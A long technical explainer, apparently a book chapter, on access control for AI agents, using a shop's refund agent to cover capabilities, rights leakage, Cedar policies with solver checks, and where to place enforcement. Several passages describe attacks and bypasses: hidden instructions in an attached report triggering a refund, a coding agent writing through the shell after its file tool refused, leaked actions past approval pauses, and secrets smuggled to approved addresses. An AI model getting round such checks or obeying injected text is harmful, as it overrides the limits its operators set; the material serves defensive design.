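Norm Hardy described the original case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A computer company allowed its compiler to write usage statistics into a system directory that also held the billing records. The compiler let users name a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had both its own permissions and the user's, and it could not apply only the user's to the file the user had named. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that combines an object with the permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not give it one.

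The refund token follows the same principle, since it combines order 4471 with the permission to refund it. Suppose Ann writes, "Please refund order 5210 as well," and 5210 is Ben's. A worker with its own identity and a general permission for refunds up to $500 would be a confused deputy, because the payment service would accept its call. With Ann recorded as the subject, the token service looks up 5210 and issues no token because the order is not hers. If the worker tries to use its token for 4471 instead, the payment service rejects the call because the order numbers differ.

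Recording the customer, requesting a typed permission and narrowing it therefore prevent this attack, but only if the name "Ann" comes from her login. If the token service accepted a name that the worker had copied from the conversation, the token service would become the confused deputy.

The remaining steps help much less. Registration makes the log more accurate, and revocation can prevent a second bad payment. Short lifetimes and key binding protect against theft, but the attacker in this case has stolen nothing. Similarly, Thakker told Help Net Security that a proxy that adds credentials to every request is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions," even though the agent never holds the secret.

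According to Biometric Update, NIST's tenets also base the defence on a combination of controls: delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and deterministic access decisions.

In one variant, Ann attaches a courier's report to her message, and hidden text in the report instructs the worker to refund the order in full. The refund passes every check because the order is hers, the amount is within the limit and the token is correct. Identity controls cannot verify whether the kettle is broken.

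### Whether a permission can leak

Each check so far concerns one token. But orchestrators create workers and pass permissions to them, so the shop also needs to know which agents could hold a permission after any number of these steps. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman started from a table of subjects, objects and rights like Anderson's, and added commands that change it. A command first checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then carries out basic operations, each of which adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not already contain it. They called a system "safe" for a right if that right cannot leak. This is a different use of the word from Schneider's safety property.

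They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, whether the chosen right can leak. The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape. Each square of the tape is a subject, linked to the next square by a right of ownership. Other rights stand for the symbols on the tape, the commands carry out the machine's steps, and creating a subject extends the tape. The chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore always determine whether a computation will finish, which no algorithm can do.

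Despite this result, it may still be possible to analyse a particular shop's system. For example, the question is decidable if every command performs only one basic operation. That restriction is too severe for agents, because creating a worker and recording who controls it takes two operations.

Ravi Sandhu found more useful restrictions in *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (1992). Every subject and object gets a type when it is created and keeps that type permanently, and each command specifies the types it applies to. An algorithm can then decide whether a right can leak, provided that the system meets two further conditions:

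- **It is monotonic.** No command removes a right or destroys a subject or object.
- **Creation is acyclic.** Draw an arrow from each type to every type that it can create. No path along the arrows leads back to its starting point.

In the shop, humans create orchestrators, orchestrators create workers, and workers create nothing. The arrows run from human to orchestrator to worker and stop. Dana, the head of customer service, starts with two rights on the payment account, "refund" and "raise limit". The system has these commands:

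| Command | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A human creates an orchestrator | None | The human controls the new orchestrator |
| An orchestrator creates a worker | None | The orchestrator controls the new worker |
| A human gives an orchestrator "refund" or "raise limit" | The human controls the orchestrator and holds the right | The orchestrator holds it too |
| An orchestrator gives a worker "refund" | The orchestrator controls the worker and holds the right | The worker holds it too |
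| An orchestrator copies all its account rights to a worker, for debugging | The orchestrator controls the worker | The worker holds the same account rights |

To find out whether a worker can ever obtain "raise limit", the shop creates one orchestrator for Dana and one worker for that orchestrator. One of each is enough, because a second worker from the same orchestrator could gain only the rights that the first could. The shop then applies every command wherever its condition holds until the table stops changing. Dana gives both rights to the orchestrator, the debugging command copies both to the worker, and nothing further changes. The worker now holds "raise limit", so the right can leak, even though each command might look reasonable to the developer who added it. Without the debugging command, the worker would end up with only "refund".

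If workers can also create orchestrators, perhaps to divide up a large job, an arrow runs from worker back to orchestrator and creation is no longer acyclic. The types are still fixed and no command removes anything, but the procedure never finishes, because it must give the first orchestrator a worker, that worker an orchestrator, and so on. This chain can serve as the tape in the 1976 proof.

The shop's system can still be safe without the theorem's guarantee. If agents can only pass on rights they already hold, no agent can gain a right that nobody above it had, however long the chain. But the shop has to find and check that argument itself. It could instead limit the depth by defining separate types for first-level and second-level orchestrators and letting second-level workers create nothing. The chain of arrows then ends again, so the algorithm works.

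The shop can run the analysis as if it never revoked rights, even though removing rights seems to violate the monotonic condition. The commands check only that rights are present, so revocation can block commands but never enable new ones. If the analysis shows that no worker can get "raise limit", that result still holds when the shop revokes rights.

The algorithm can also be slow. Sandhu proved the decidable case NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large system. He also showed that limiting each command to three parameters allows a solution in polynomial time without reducing what the monotonic model can express. The shop's commands stay within this limit, since none involves more than a giver, a receiver and an account.

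The analysis covers which agents hold a right but not which agents can influence its use. A worker without the "raise limit" right could still send the orchestrator a message that persuades it to raise the limit. The table would not show this confused deputy problem.

### Official guidance and unfinished standards

Six cyber security agencies jointly published the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. According to Zuplo, which sells API management software, it advises organisations to limit entitlements "to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed." In the refund token, these are the order number, the permitted action and the expiry time. The guidance also recommends replacing fixed, long-lived credentials. It does not bind most organisations, and practice lags behind it. In the Kiteworks survey, 63 per cent of respondents could not hold an agent to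 its intended purpose.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out NIST's ten tenets. Under the tenets, as Biometric Update summarises them, every agent is an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. People become involved when the stakes rise, and the system records the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter. Organisations apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment and the data and tools it can use.

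NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) had asked for comments on agent identity in February 2026 and received about 650 by email. *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a Biometric Update conference report, quotes Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the tenets, on why the request was unusual: "Normally, standards are in a much more mature place" when the NCCoE begins such work. More respondents favoured extending existing standards than designing new ones. The NCCoE plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems.

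The least settled step is repeated delegation, in which one agent starts a second, which then calls a third. NIST treats this as an open question, according to WorkOS, a company that sells login software. RFC 8693 can record such a chain, but every organisation along it has to trust the token services and agree on what the permissions mean.

Several projects at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, address parts of this problem. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) covers how programs identify themselves across different systems. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets an application use a company's single sign-on to get access to another application. NIST described both as emerging standards in August 2026. Another specification defines Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry a request's details along a chain of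 services and help narrow the authority at each step.

The Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools, uses OAuth for authorization. Its June 2025 revision requires a client to specify which tool server a token is for, and forbids the server to pass that token on to another service. This prevents one form of the confused deputy problem, in which a downstream service accepts a token issued for the tool server. The tool server must obtain a separate token for its own calls, but the revision does not specify how that token should record the customer and the earlier agents. Authorization is also optional, so a builder cannot assume that a tool server checks tokens just because it supports the protocol.

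The shop has less control when the agent belongs to someone else. If Ann gives her password to a shopping assistant, the shop may be unable to tell the assistant from Ann. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for secure login, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says that work is at an early stage. Until such credentials exist, a token with "Ann" in the subject field proves only that someone, possibly her assistant, logged in to her account.

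## Writing and checking policy as code

Worker 3's token identifies who is acting, for which customer and on which order, but the decision point also needs the shop's refund rule in a form that a program can evaluate. The shop writes the rule in Cedar, the open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that Salfeld-Nebgen's deployment rule also uses.

### The refund policy in Cedar

Two rules cover a single refund:

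```
// Rule 1
permit (
  principal in Role::"refundWorkers",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.owner == context.customer &&
  resource.ageDays < 30
};

// Rule 2
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.amountCents > 50000 }
unless { context.staffApproved };
```

The first word of each rule is its effect, and the brackets contain its scope. In rule 1, the first line of the scope requires the caller to be in the group of refund workers. The second requires the action to be issuing a refund, and the third accepts any order. The "when" block also requires the order to belong to the customer the worker is acting for and to be under 30 days old.

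Rule 2 covers every caller and forbids refunds above 50,000 cents ($500) unless staff have approved them. The amounts are in cents because Cedar's ordinary numbers are whole numbers.

The application supplies the facts with each request. It takes the customer from the token, the amount from the tool call, the approval from the shop's records, and the order's owner and age from the order database. Cedar does not check these facts, so the shop has to secure them separately, for example with signed statements like those in Salfeld-Nebgen's design.

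Here are three requests that worker 3 makes on Ann's behalf:

| Request | Rule 1 (permit) | Rule 2 (forbid) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 on Ann's order, 12 days old | True | False | Allow |
| $180 on Ben's order, 12 days old | False | False | Deny, because no rule permits it |
| $620 on Ann's order, 12 days old, no approval | True | True | Deny, because the forbid rule overrides the permit |

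Cedar can only return "allow" or "deny", but it also reports which rules determined the result. The shop's application can therefore refuse the second request outright and send the third to staff.

### How Cedar decides

Cedar's documentation gives the decision algorithm in three steps:

1. If any forbid rule is true for the request, the answer is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule is true, the answer is Allow.
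3. Otherwise, the answer is Deny.

Cedar allows a request exactly when at least one permit rule is true and no forbid rule is true. If rules of both kinds are true, Cedar denies the request, which engineers call "forbid overrides permit". If no rule is true, Cedar also denies the request, which they call "default deny". If a rule produces an error, for example by referring to an attribute that the request lacks, Cedar ignores that rule when making its decision.

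The order of the rules does not matter because the answer depends only on whether each set is empty. A rule cannot change any data or use another rule's result, so Cedar gets the same two sets whatever order it evaluates the rules in. Two teams can therefore keep their rules in separate files without agreeing on which file comes first. A reader can also be sure that no permit rule elsewhere cancels rule 2.

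### Cedar, Rego and XACML

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine that many companies use to check cloud infrastructure. XACML is an older standard based on XML. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) compare both with the Cedar language. Most of them worked at AWS, which developed Cedar, so their judgements of readability deserve some caution, but the technical differences are easier to verify.

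| | Cedar | Rego | XACML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive power | Conditions on attributes, groups and relationships, without general loops | Searches and computations over nested data | Conditions on attributes, with a choice of methods for combining rules |
| Evaluation time | Always terminates, usually in linear time | Usually polynomial, exponential in the worst case | Polynomial |
| Missing data | The rule produces an error and Cedar skips it | The expression is undefined, which does not count as an error | The author chooses between an empty value and an "indeterminate" result |
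| Automated analysis | Exact answers for policies that pass the type checker | Difficult, because no algorithm can compare all programs in Datalog, the language family behind Rego | Tools exist for parts of the language |

Rego suits rules that have to search a large structure, such as a configuration file with hundreds of nested settings. It has no built-in meaning for "allow" or "deny", so each team defines its own, which later readers have to learn. XACML suits an organisation that already runs it, and it can attach obligations to a decision, such as an instruction to log the access. Policy writers also choose how XACML rules combine. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, a vendor's manual for a more readable XACML syntax, lists nine methods. One lets the first applicable rule decide, so reordering rules can change the decision, and another permits everything that no rule denies.

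Policy writers also need to handle missing data carefully in Rego. Suppose a rule denies large refunds when "not input.staff_approved" holds. If the field is absent, "input.staff_approved" is undefined, so "not input.staff_approved" is true and the rule denies the refund. If the rule instead uses "input.staff_approved == false", which looks equivalent, the comparison is undefined when the field is absent, and the rule does not deny the refund.

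Cutler and colleagues also found that Cedar's median time was 43 to 81 times shorter than Rego's across three example applications. But Rego's median in the largest test of a file-sharing application was only 0.7 milliseconds, and an agent usually waits far longer for its model. For the refund agent, the stronger argument for Cedar is that the shop can prove things about its policy.

### Checking the policy before deployment

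The first check compares the policy with a schema, which declares the types of everything the policy mentions:

```
entity Role;
entity Customer;
entity Worker in [Role];
entity Order { owner: Customer, ageDays: Long };
action issueRefund appliesTo {
  principal: [Worker],
  resource: [Order],
  context: { customer: Customer,
             amountCents: Long,
             staffApproved: Bool }
};
```

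If a developer mistypes an attribute as "resource.agDays", Cedar's validator reports that orders have no such attribute. In Cedar's example, the validator catches a misspelt "numberOfLatpops" and a comparison between a person's name and the number 3. It can also warn that a rule can never be true. An accepted policy will not produce type errors, provided that the requests and stored data fit the schema and every entity the policy looks up exists. The shop therefore also has to check incoming requests against the schema.

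The validator cannot detect that a $5,000 limit should be $500, or the reverse, since both are numbers. The next step is unit tests, each of which pairs a fixed request with the answer the shop expects. The shop reruns all of them whenever someone edits the policy. The most useful tests are on either side of a limit: $500.00 and $500.01, day 29 and day 30, with approval and without. A test for a denial should also check the reason. If the test for Ben's order uses a caller outside the refund group, Cedar will deny the request even after someone deletes the ownership condition.

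Tests cover only the requests that someone thought of. The third check uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. Suppose the shop wants to prove that Cedar never allows a refund above $500 without approval. Let O stand for the conditions of rule 1, L for "the amount is above $500" and S for "staff have approved". Cedar allows a refund when

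O ∧ ¬(L ∧ ¬S)

A refund breaks the shop's requirement if Cedar allows it while L ∧ ¬S is true:

O ∧ ¬(L ∧ ¬S) ∧ (L ∧ ¬S)

The last two parts contradict each other, so no combination of request and order data can satisfy the formula. Two rules are few enough to check by hand, but a solver can also check policies that are too long for that.

When a property fails, the solver returns a counterexample. Suppose the shop asks whether every refund that Cedar allows is for a positive amount. The solver might return a refund of minus one cent on one of Ann's recent orders. Rule 1 permits it, and rule 2 doesn't apply because minus one is not above 50,000. Depending on the payment service, that request could cause an error or charge Ann's card. A third rule that forbids amounts of zero or less fixes this.

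The solver can also compare two versions of a policy. Cutler and colleagues split a rule covering two actions, "write" and "triage", into two rules that each named one action. The two versions were equivalent until the schema gained a new action grouped under "write", which only the original rule covered. Translating and solving such comparisons took 75 milliseconds on average, fast enough to run on every edit.

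These answers are exact because Cedar's designers limited what the language can express. For example, a group cannot be a member of itself, even indirectly. Encoding that rule for every possible group would make the problem undecidable, so Cedar's translator encodes it only for the finite set of entities that the policy can reach. By 2026 the analysis was available from Cedar's command line, where *AutoCedar* (2026) uses it with the cvc5 solver.

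The proof covers one request at a time, so it cannot establish the daily limit, which needs a running total from outside Cedar.

### How far to trust Cedar itself

A proof about a policy holds in practice only if the engine evaluates the policy correctly. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers addressed this by modeling Cedar's evaluator, authorizer and validator compactly in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that the model follows the decision algorithm, gives the same answer regardless of the order in which rules are evaluated, and always terminates. They also proved that a validated policy produces no type errors, and that Cedar can skip irrelevant rules without changing the decision.

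Applications run a separate program, written in Rust for speed, which has 15,693 lines to the Lean model's 1,673. The developers compare the two with differential testing, in which they give both programs the same randomly generated policies, data and requests and look for different answers. Each set of tests runs for six hours a day, and most generate millions of inputs. Other tests check properties of the Rust code directly.

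Attempting the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and random testing found 21 more across Cedar. The two methods caught different mistakes. The proof attempts exposed a bug that made the validator run forever on inputs so rare that the random tests never produced one. Testing showed that an early version measured the length of a text differently in Lean and in Rust. The developers eventually dropped the length feature because it confused users.

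The proofs do not cover the parser, which turns policy text into a form that Cedar can evaluate. The parser has no Lean model, and the random tests missed some malformed policies that it wrongly accepted. The tests also missed an error in the Rust version of "in", the operator that rule 1 uses to check group membership. The developers have fixed every bug they list. In 2024, the translation to the solver had been proven only on paper, and a Lean proof was under way. A builder can therefore treat Cedar's design as proven and its code as unusually well tested.

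### Common faults and how they show

Suppose the application omits the "staffApproved" attribute unless someone has approved the refund. When a worker requests an unapproved refund of $620, rule 1 is true. Rule 2 produces an error because the amount is above the limit and Cedar then tries to read the missing attribute. Cedar skips rule 2 and allows the refund. A $180 refund causes no error because Cedar stops evaluating rule 2 after checking the amount. The error therefore occurs only on unapproved refunds above the limit, which rule 2 is meant to block.

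The blog One Cloud Please describes the same fault in a rule that forbids connections to an administrative system unless the request comes from the right network. The application omitted the network field for outside requests, so Cedar allowed them. The only sign was an error message in the diagnostics returned with the decision.

Cedar's designers deliberately chose to skip rules that produce errors. They considered denying every request that triggers an error, but then one faulty rule added to 100 working ones could shut down the whole application. Version 4.11.0 still treats a rule with an error as not true. Skipping is safe for permit rules, since an error only removes a permission, but an error in a forbid rule removes a prohibition. A shop that pays out money should refuse any request whose diagnostics contain an error. It should also make the staffApproved attribute required in the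 schema, or write the exception as "context has staffApproved && context.staffApproved", which is false when the attribute is missing.

**An over-broad permit.** A developer wants workers to be able to look up delivery dates and adds this rule:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"refundWorkers",
  action,
  resource
)
when { resource.owner == context.customer };
```

The second line of the scope doesn't name an action, so the rule covers refunds too. Ann can now get $180 back on an order that is 90 days old. The 30-day condition in rule 1 doesn't prevent this, because it limits only that rule, and Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. No error appears, and the log lists the new rule as the reason for the payment. Comparing the old and new policies with a solver would return the 90-day refund as a counterexample. Limits that must always hold belong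 in forbid rules, like the one that would still block a $620 refund here.

**Two rules can jointly allow too much.** One rule lets workers correct an order's date when the warehouse has recorded it wrongly, and another lets them refund recent orders. A worker can change the date of an old order and then refund it. Each request is legitimate by itself, and Cedar evaluates them separately. To find such combinations, the shop can list every fact that the refund rule reads and then use the solver to check whether a refund worker may change any of them.

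A coded policy can drift from the written rule it implements. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example. The stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it wrongly denies a refund of exactly $500. The rule passes type checking, and a solver would find the mistake only if someone had first given it the correct limit. A unit test at exactly $500 would expose it. Drift can also begin with a change to the written rule, as when a manager shortens the refund period in the staff handbook and nobody tells the developers.

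### Policies written by language models

Most organisations keep their rules in prose, so researchers are building systems that use a language model to translate them into code. *AutoCedar* has a model write Cedar policies and uses the solver to check them against formal targets. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) generates Cedar from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. A program checks the Cedar for syntax errors, schema violations and contradictions, while a second model judges whether the meaning is right. The policy must pass the program's checks before the system releases it, but those checks would not catch an error of meaning such as AWS's "less than 500".

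*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) limits the model to filling in a fixed template. A grammar keeps the model's output in the right format, and an ordinary compiler builds the policy. This prevents malformed policies, but the model can still put the wrong condition into a well-formed template.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting and validating the prose, rather than writing the code. For example, the limit in "refunds are limited to $500" could apply to each refund, each order or each customer, and each reading can be written as valid Cedar. *RAISE* (2026) removes some of the guesswork by giving the model a schema and a detailed requirement, but someone has to write both.

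Accuracy figures need careful reading because they measure different things. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies* reports that an earlier method, which used no language model, identified the right type of rule for only 33 to 74 per cent of sentences, depending on the dataset. This is a low baseline for newer systems. It is also a poor guide to whether a whole policy would be right, since a rule of the right type can still have the wrong limit, and errors accumulate across rules. If a model translated each rule correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all of a 20-rule policy right only 36 per cent of the time.

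Test data can also make the task too easy. *AutoCedar* includes 200 requirements with known correct policies. Its researchers first wrote formal specifications with help from a model, and a compiler turned them into Cedar policies. A model then rewrote each specification as prose. Prose derived from a complete formal rule probably has fewer gaps than a real staff handbook, so a high score on these requirements may not mean similar accuracy on a handbook.

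The shop can have someone write a few correct policies by hand for its own rules, then use the solver to compare the model's versions with them. The solver returns each difference as a concrete request that one version allows and the other denies, such as a refund of exactly $500. Dana, the head of customer service, can say which answer is right without knowing Cedar.

### Policy layers in agent platforms

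Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, evaluates Cedar policies when an agent calls a tool through its gateway. In AWS's refund example, the principal is the user identified in the OAuth token, the action is the refund tool and the resource is the gateway. Conditions can refer to the tool's arguments and to information in the token.

This is a problem for the 30-day rule, because an order's age is normally in neither place. The shop could make the age an argument of the refund tool, but then the model would supply the fact meant to restrict it. A better solution is for the token service to include the age in the token, since it already looks up the order before issuing one.

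Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, still in beta, is a shared format for connecting policies to agents built with different software. A configuration file names the policy and the points at which the agent's application must consult it. The eight possible points are start-up, user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, final output, and shutdown. In Microsoft's example, a Rego policy runs before each tool call and stops an email agent from writing to outside recipients. The same file works in Python and Node applications.

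A policy under this specification can return "allow", "warn", "deny" or "escalate". Returning "escalate" would send the $620 refund to staff without the extra step that Cedar needs. If the policy or the evidence for it can't be processed, the action is denied. But an undefined value in Rego doesn't count as a failure, so the policy author still has to write rules that work when a field is absent.

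The specification also keeps no state between checks, so if a rule depends on earlier steps, the application has to record them and include them in the next request. The policy can use results from classifiers or other language models, but although it applies its rule consistently, those results may vary from one run to the next.

Oracle has built a prototype that adds a second check alongside an OPA policy. The check locks in the user's request at the start and blocks actions outside it. If a user asks for a sales report, the agent can't delete the file, even if the user has permission to. In the shop, this would stop a worker from refunding an order when Ann had only asked where her parcel was, although both refund rules would have allowed the payment.

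### Duties that follow a permission

Suppose the shop wants Dana to hear about every refund above $500 within a day. A Cedar rule can require a notification before the payment, but it cannot create a duty to send one afterwards. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a richer language that can express such duties. "Deontic" refers to the logic of permission, prohibition and duty. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's permission to install software on a company's machine carries an obligation to notify the head of security.

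Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, describe a similar design as Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ). Given a request q and a set of policies Π, the engine returns a decision d and a set of obligations Γ. XACML has long done something like this, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it doesn't track whether anyone carries out the obligations. Their prototype registers each obligation with a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes.

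The guarantee is only that the obligation is created. The prototype adds the obligation to the tool's result for the agent to act on, and the agent may ignore it. If the notification is essential, the shop should have ordinary software send it as part of the payment.

The language also has dispensations, which waive an obligation, and explicit priorities between rules. The main example is a payments agent that may not make high-value payments by itself. Treasury approval overrides the ban, and the approved payment creates a duty to file a regulatory report, which is waived for certain exempt recipients. In the paper's description, the duty applies only to payments above the reporting threshold, but the printed rule applies it to every payment the treasury has approved.

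Joshi and colleagues argue that Cedar cannot express such priorities, because a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. Cedar can often reach the same decision with an exception inside the forbid rule, as rule 2 does for staff approval. The difference matters more when separate authorities write the rules, because whoever writes the forbid rule then has to know every exception in advance.

They make a similar argument about categories. A rule in their language can ban access to all health records and automatically cover any new type of record that someone later declares to be a health record. A Cedar rule can also cover everything in a group, but someone has to put each record in the right group.

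In early measurements, the prototype answered in under 10 milliseconds. It denies the request after any internal failure, which avoids the skipped-rule problem in Cedar. However, it only simulates verifying credentials, and its language still lacks tools for analysing policies before deployment. Using it for the refund agent would mean giving up the proof that no large refund goes out without approval, in exchange for duties that the payment software can handle itself.

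## Placing enforcement so that no action goes around it

The proof that Cedar never allows an unapproved refund above $500 covers only the requests that reach Cedar, so the shop also needs complete mediation, meaning that every refund request must go through Cedar. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents can lack complete mediation. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the agent's most permissive mode, but the tool that runs shell commands had no such check in that mode. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had refused. A model can get around a check this way without being hostile, just by trying another tool after an error.

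A builder can put the check in any of four places:

| Place | What the check can inspect | What can go around it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | The conversation, the tool call and its arguments | Code in the same program, and scripts that a tool starts | Developers must add it to every program |
| A gateway in front of the tools | The caller, tool and arguments of each call | Any direct route to a tool | One more service that has to stay up |
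| The tool's own service | Every request to that service, from any caller, and the service's records | Another service with the same effect | Changes to each service |
| The operating system or network | Files, processes and connections, including those of scripts | Forbidden content sent over a permitted connection | Difficult setup and blocked legitimate work |

### Inside the agent's program

The quickest way to add enforcement is to import a library or wrap each tool in a function that checks the policy. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification works this way, so it relies on the application to call the check and enforce the result.

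*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) explains that such a library cannot be a security boundary because it has the same privileges as the rest of the program. Other code there can skip the library, replace it or change its answer without exploiting any flaw in it. An agent that can run code inside its own program can therefore bypass the library in these ways, but a refund worker that can only produce tool calls cannot.

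Mistakes are the more likely problem for the shop. Khan (2026) points out in *Stop Means Stop* that a tool the developer forgets to wrap runs unchecked, and no error appears. Khan also tested the approval pauses in five agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. In all five, a pause stopped one action while others from the same step went ahead. Suppose a worker requests a $620 refund and, in the same step, an email telling Ann that the money is coming. The framework holds the refund but sends the email, which cannot be recalled if the refund is later rejected.

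Of 1,200 runs with live models, 215 leaked an action this way. The rate may be much lower in ordinary use, because the fault did not appear on a more natural customer service benchmark, where the models made their changes one at a time.

### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a separate service that receives the agent's calls and passes on the permitted ones. *Mandato* (2026) describes one for the Model Context Protocol. Agents connect to it as if it were the tool server, and it connects to the real servers, so neither side needs new code. The real servers accept connections only from the gateway, which they verify by its cryptographic identity. Without that rule, an agent that found a server's address could call the server directly and bypass the gateway.

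A gateway that checks an agent's tool calls does not check everything that follows from them. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that puts a "git commit" command, which records a software change, into a script and runs the script later. A rule against committing before the tests pass does not match the tool call that runs the script, because the call names only the script.

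InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* warns that slow checks lead to direct access outside the gateway, and sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for each policy decision.

### The tool's own service

The payment service is the last program the shop controls before money moves. A check there covers the workers, the maintenance script and the staff. When a payment is made, the check can also read the total already refunded on the order. But it has no record of what the worker read before making the request unless another component sends one.

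The check does not cover store credit, which goes through another service. The shop also cannot add rules to a bank's or email provider's software, so it has to put its own service in front and keep the credential there.

### The operating system and the network

Rules enforced at the operating-system level apply whichever program produces the action. Zheng and colleagues attach their rules to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and follow every process the agent starts, so their system catches a commit made inside a script. It slowed agent tasks by 1.9 per cent and a heavy software build by up to 8.4 per cent. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts each system call, a program's request to the kernel, before the kernel acts on it. It can block one harmful operation in a script and let the rest run, but it relies on a language model to judge new cases.

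A simpler rule lets the tools connect only to the component that approves actions. Khan tested this and found that a forgotten wrapper then blocks the tool instead of letting it skip approval, so the developer gets an error the first time the tool runs. A network rule does not cover shared files or messages between programs on the same machine. Khan tried three such channels, and all were open under the network rule alone. A stricter kernel profile closed them.

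Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, put the entire agent in a small virtual machine and check every file change and network request on its way out. They guarantee three things, whatever the agent does:

- Every effect passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

The guarantees assume that the agent has no other channel out, that the model's provider is not working with the attacker, and that the host machine and the monitor work correctly. The checks add about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, which is negligible next to the model's response time.

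Even with these guarantees, the monitor can still release the wrong effects. A kernel rule can identify a connection to the payment provider, but not whether it carries a refund of $180 or $620. *Kairos* decrypts network traffic to read the amount. When its policy cannot settle a case, it holds the effect where possible until a language model or a person decides, and the agent continues working in the meantime. On AgentDojo, a common test of attacks hidden in an agent's data, *Kairos* cut attack success from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as without the defence. A stricter version that refused every unsettled effect was no safer, and the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of ordinary tasks.

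### An approved address is not approved content

Combined enforcement layers can undo each other's effects. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a coding agent on small tasks, some of which required it to upload a report. They first ran it in a sandbox (a restricted environment) without network access. No attack caused harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in the other, because it could not upload anything.

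They then added a service outside the sandbox that delivered requests to approved addresses. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks in which hidden instructions told the agent to include a secret, because the address was on the approved list and nothing checked the content. A filter that looked for lines from the secrets file let all the ordinary work through, but two attacks evaded it by sending the secret in a slightly different form.

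In a further test, the service delivered only content that exactly matched an approved version. This stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. When the service standardised the formatting of the content before comparing it, it accepted the reports and still stopped the attacks. These two tests had only 16 runs in total, and the whole study used small sets of tasks, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The shop therefore has to combine permission to contact the payment provider with a check on the order, the amount and the account that receives the money.

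### No credentials and no free-form commands

An agent cannot go around the check if it has no credentials that work without it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of its hosted agent service that ran model-written code in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could get them by persuading the model to read its own environment. Anthropic considered using narrower tokens, but thought this relied on guesses about what a model could not do with a limited token. It instead moved the credentials for tools into a vault outside the sandbox. A proxy fetches the credential for each session and makes the call, so the agent's software never has it. In a variant from Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a firewall adds the credential as the request leaves the sandbox.

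The shop's refund token fits this pattern as long as only the payment service holds the credential for the outside provider.

Rules are also easier to enforce on typed requests than on free-form commands, because a rule can read the fields of a typed request instead of having to recognise every way of writing the same action. In InfoQ's gateway, an agent that wants to change a company's servers can call one declared operation. It supplies the location of a plan file, the target environment and the plan's hash (a short fingerprint of the file's contents). The gateway checks the form of the request, evaluates a Rego policy and puts the job in a queue. A short-lived program then carries out the job in a temporary environment, which it deletes afterwards.

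### Approvals that fit one action and work once

Suppose Dana approves a $620 refund on order 4471. Her approval should contain a fingerprint of the whole request, including the receiving account, so that any change to the request invalidates the approval. The component that pays must recompute the fingerprint from the request it is about to execute.

InfoQ's example code omits this second step. The policy checks the hash the agent supplied, but the program that does the work applies whatever is in a fixed folder without reading the hash. The article acknowledges that nothing ties the hash to what actually runs, and presents the code as a demonstration of the design rather than a finished product.

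The payment service also has to mark the approval as used in the same step that releases the payment. Khan's gate does this with an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries an action. The gate releases each identifier only once within a run, which adds about a millisecond to each change. It also rejects anything that arrives from a run that someone has already cancelled.

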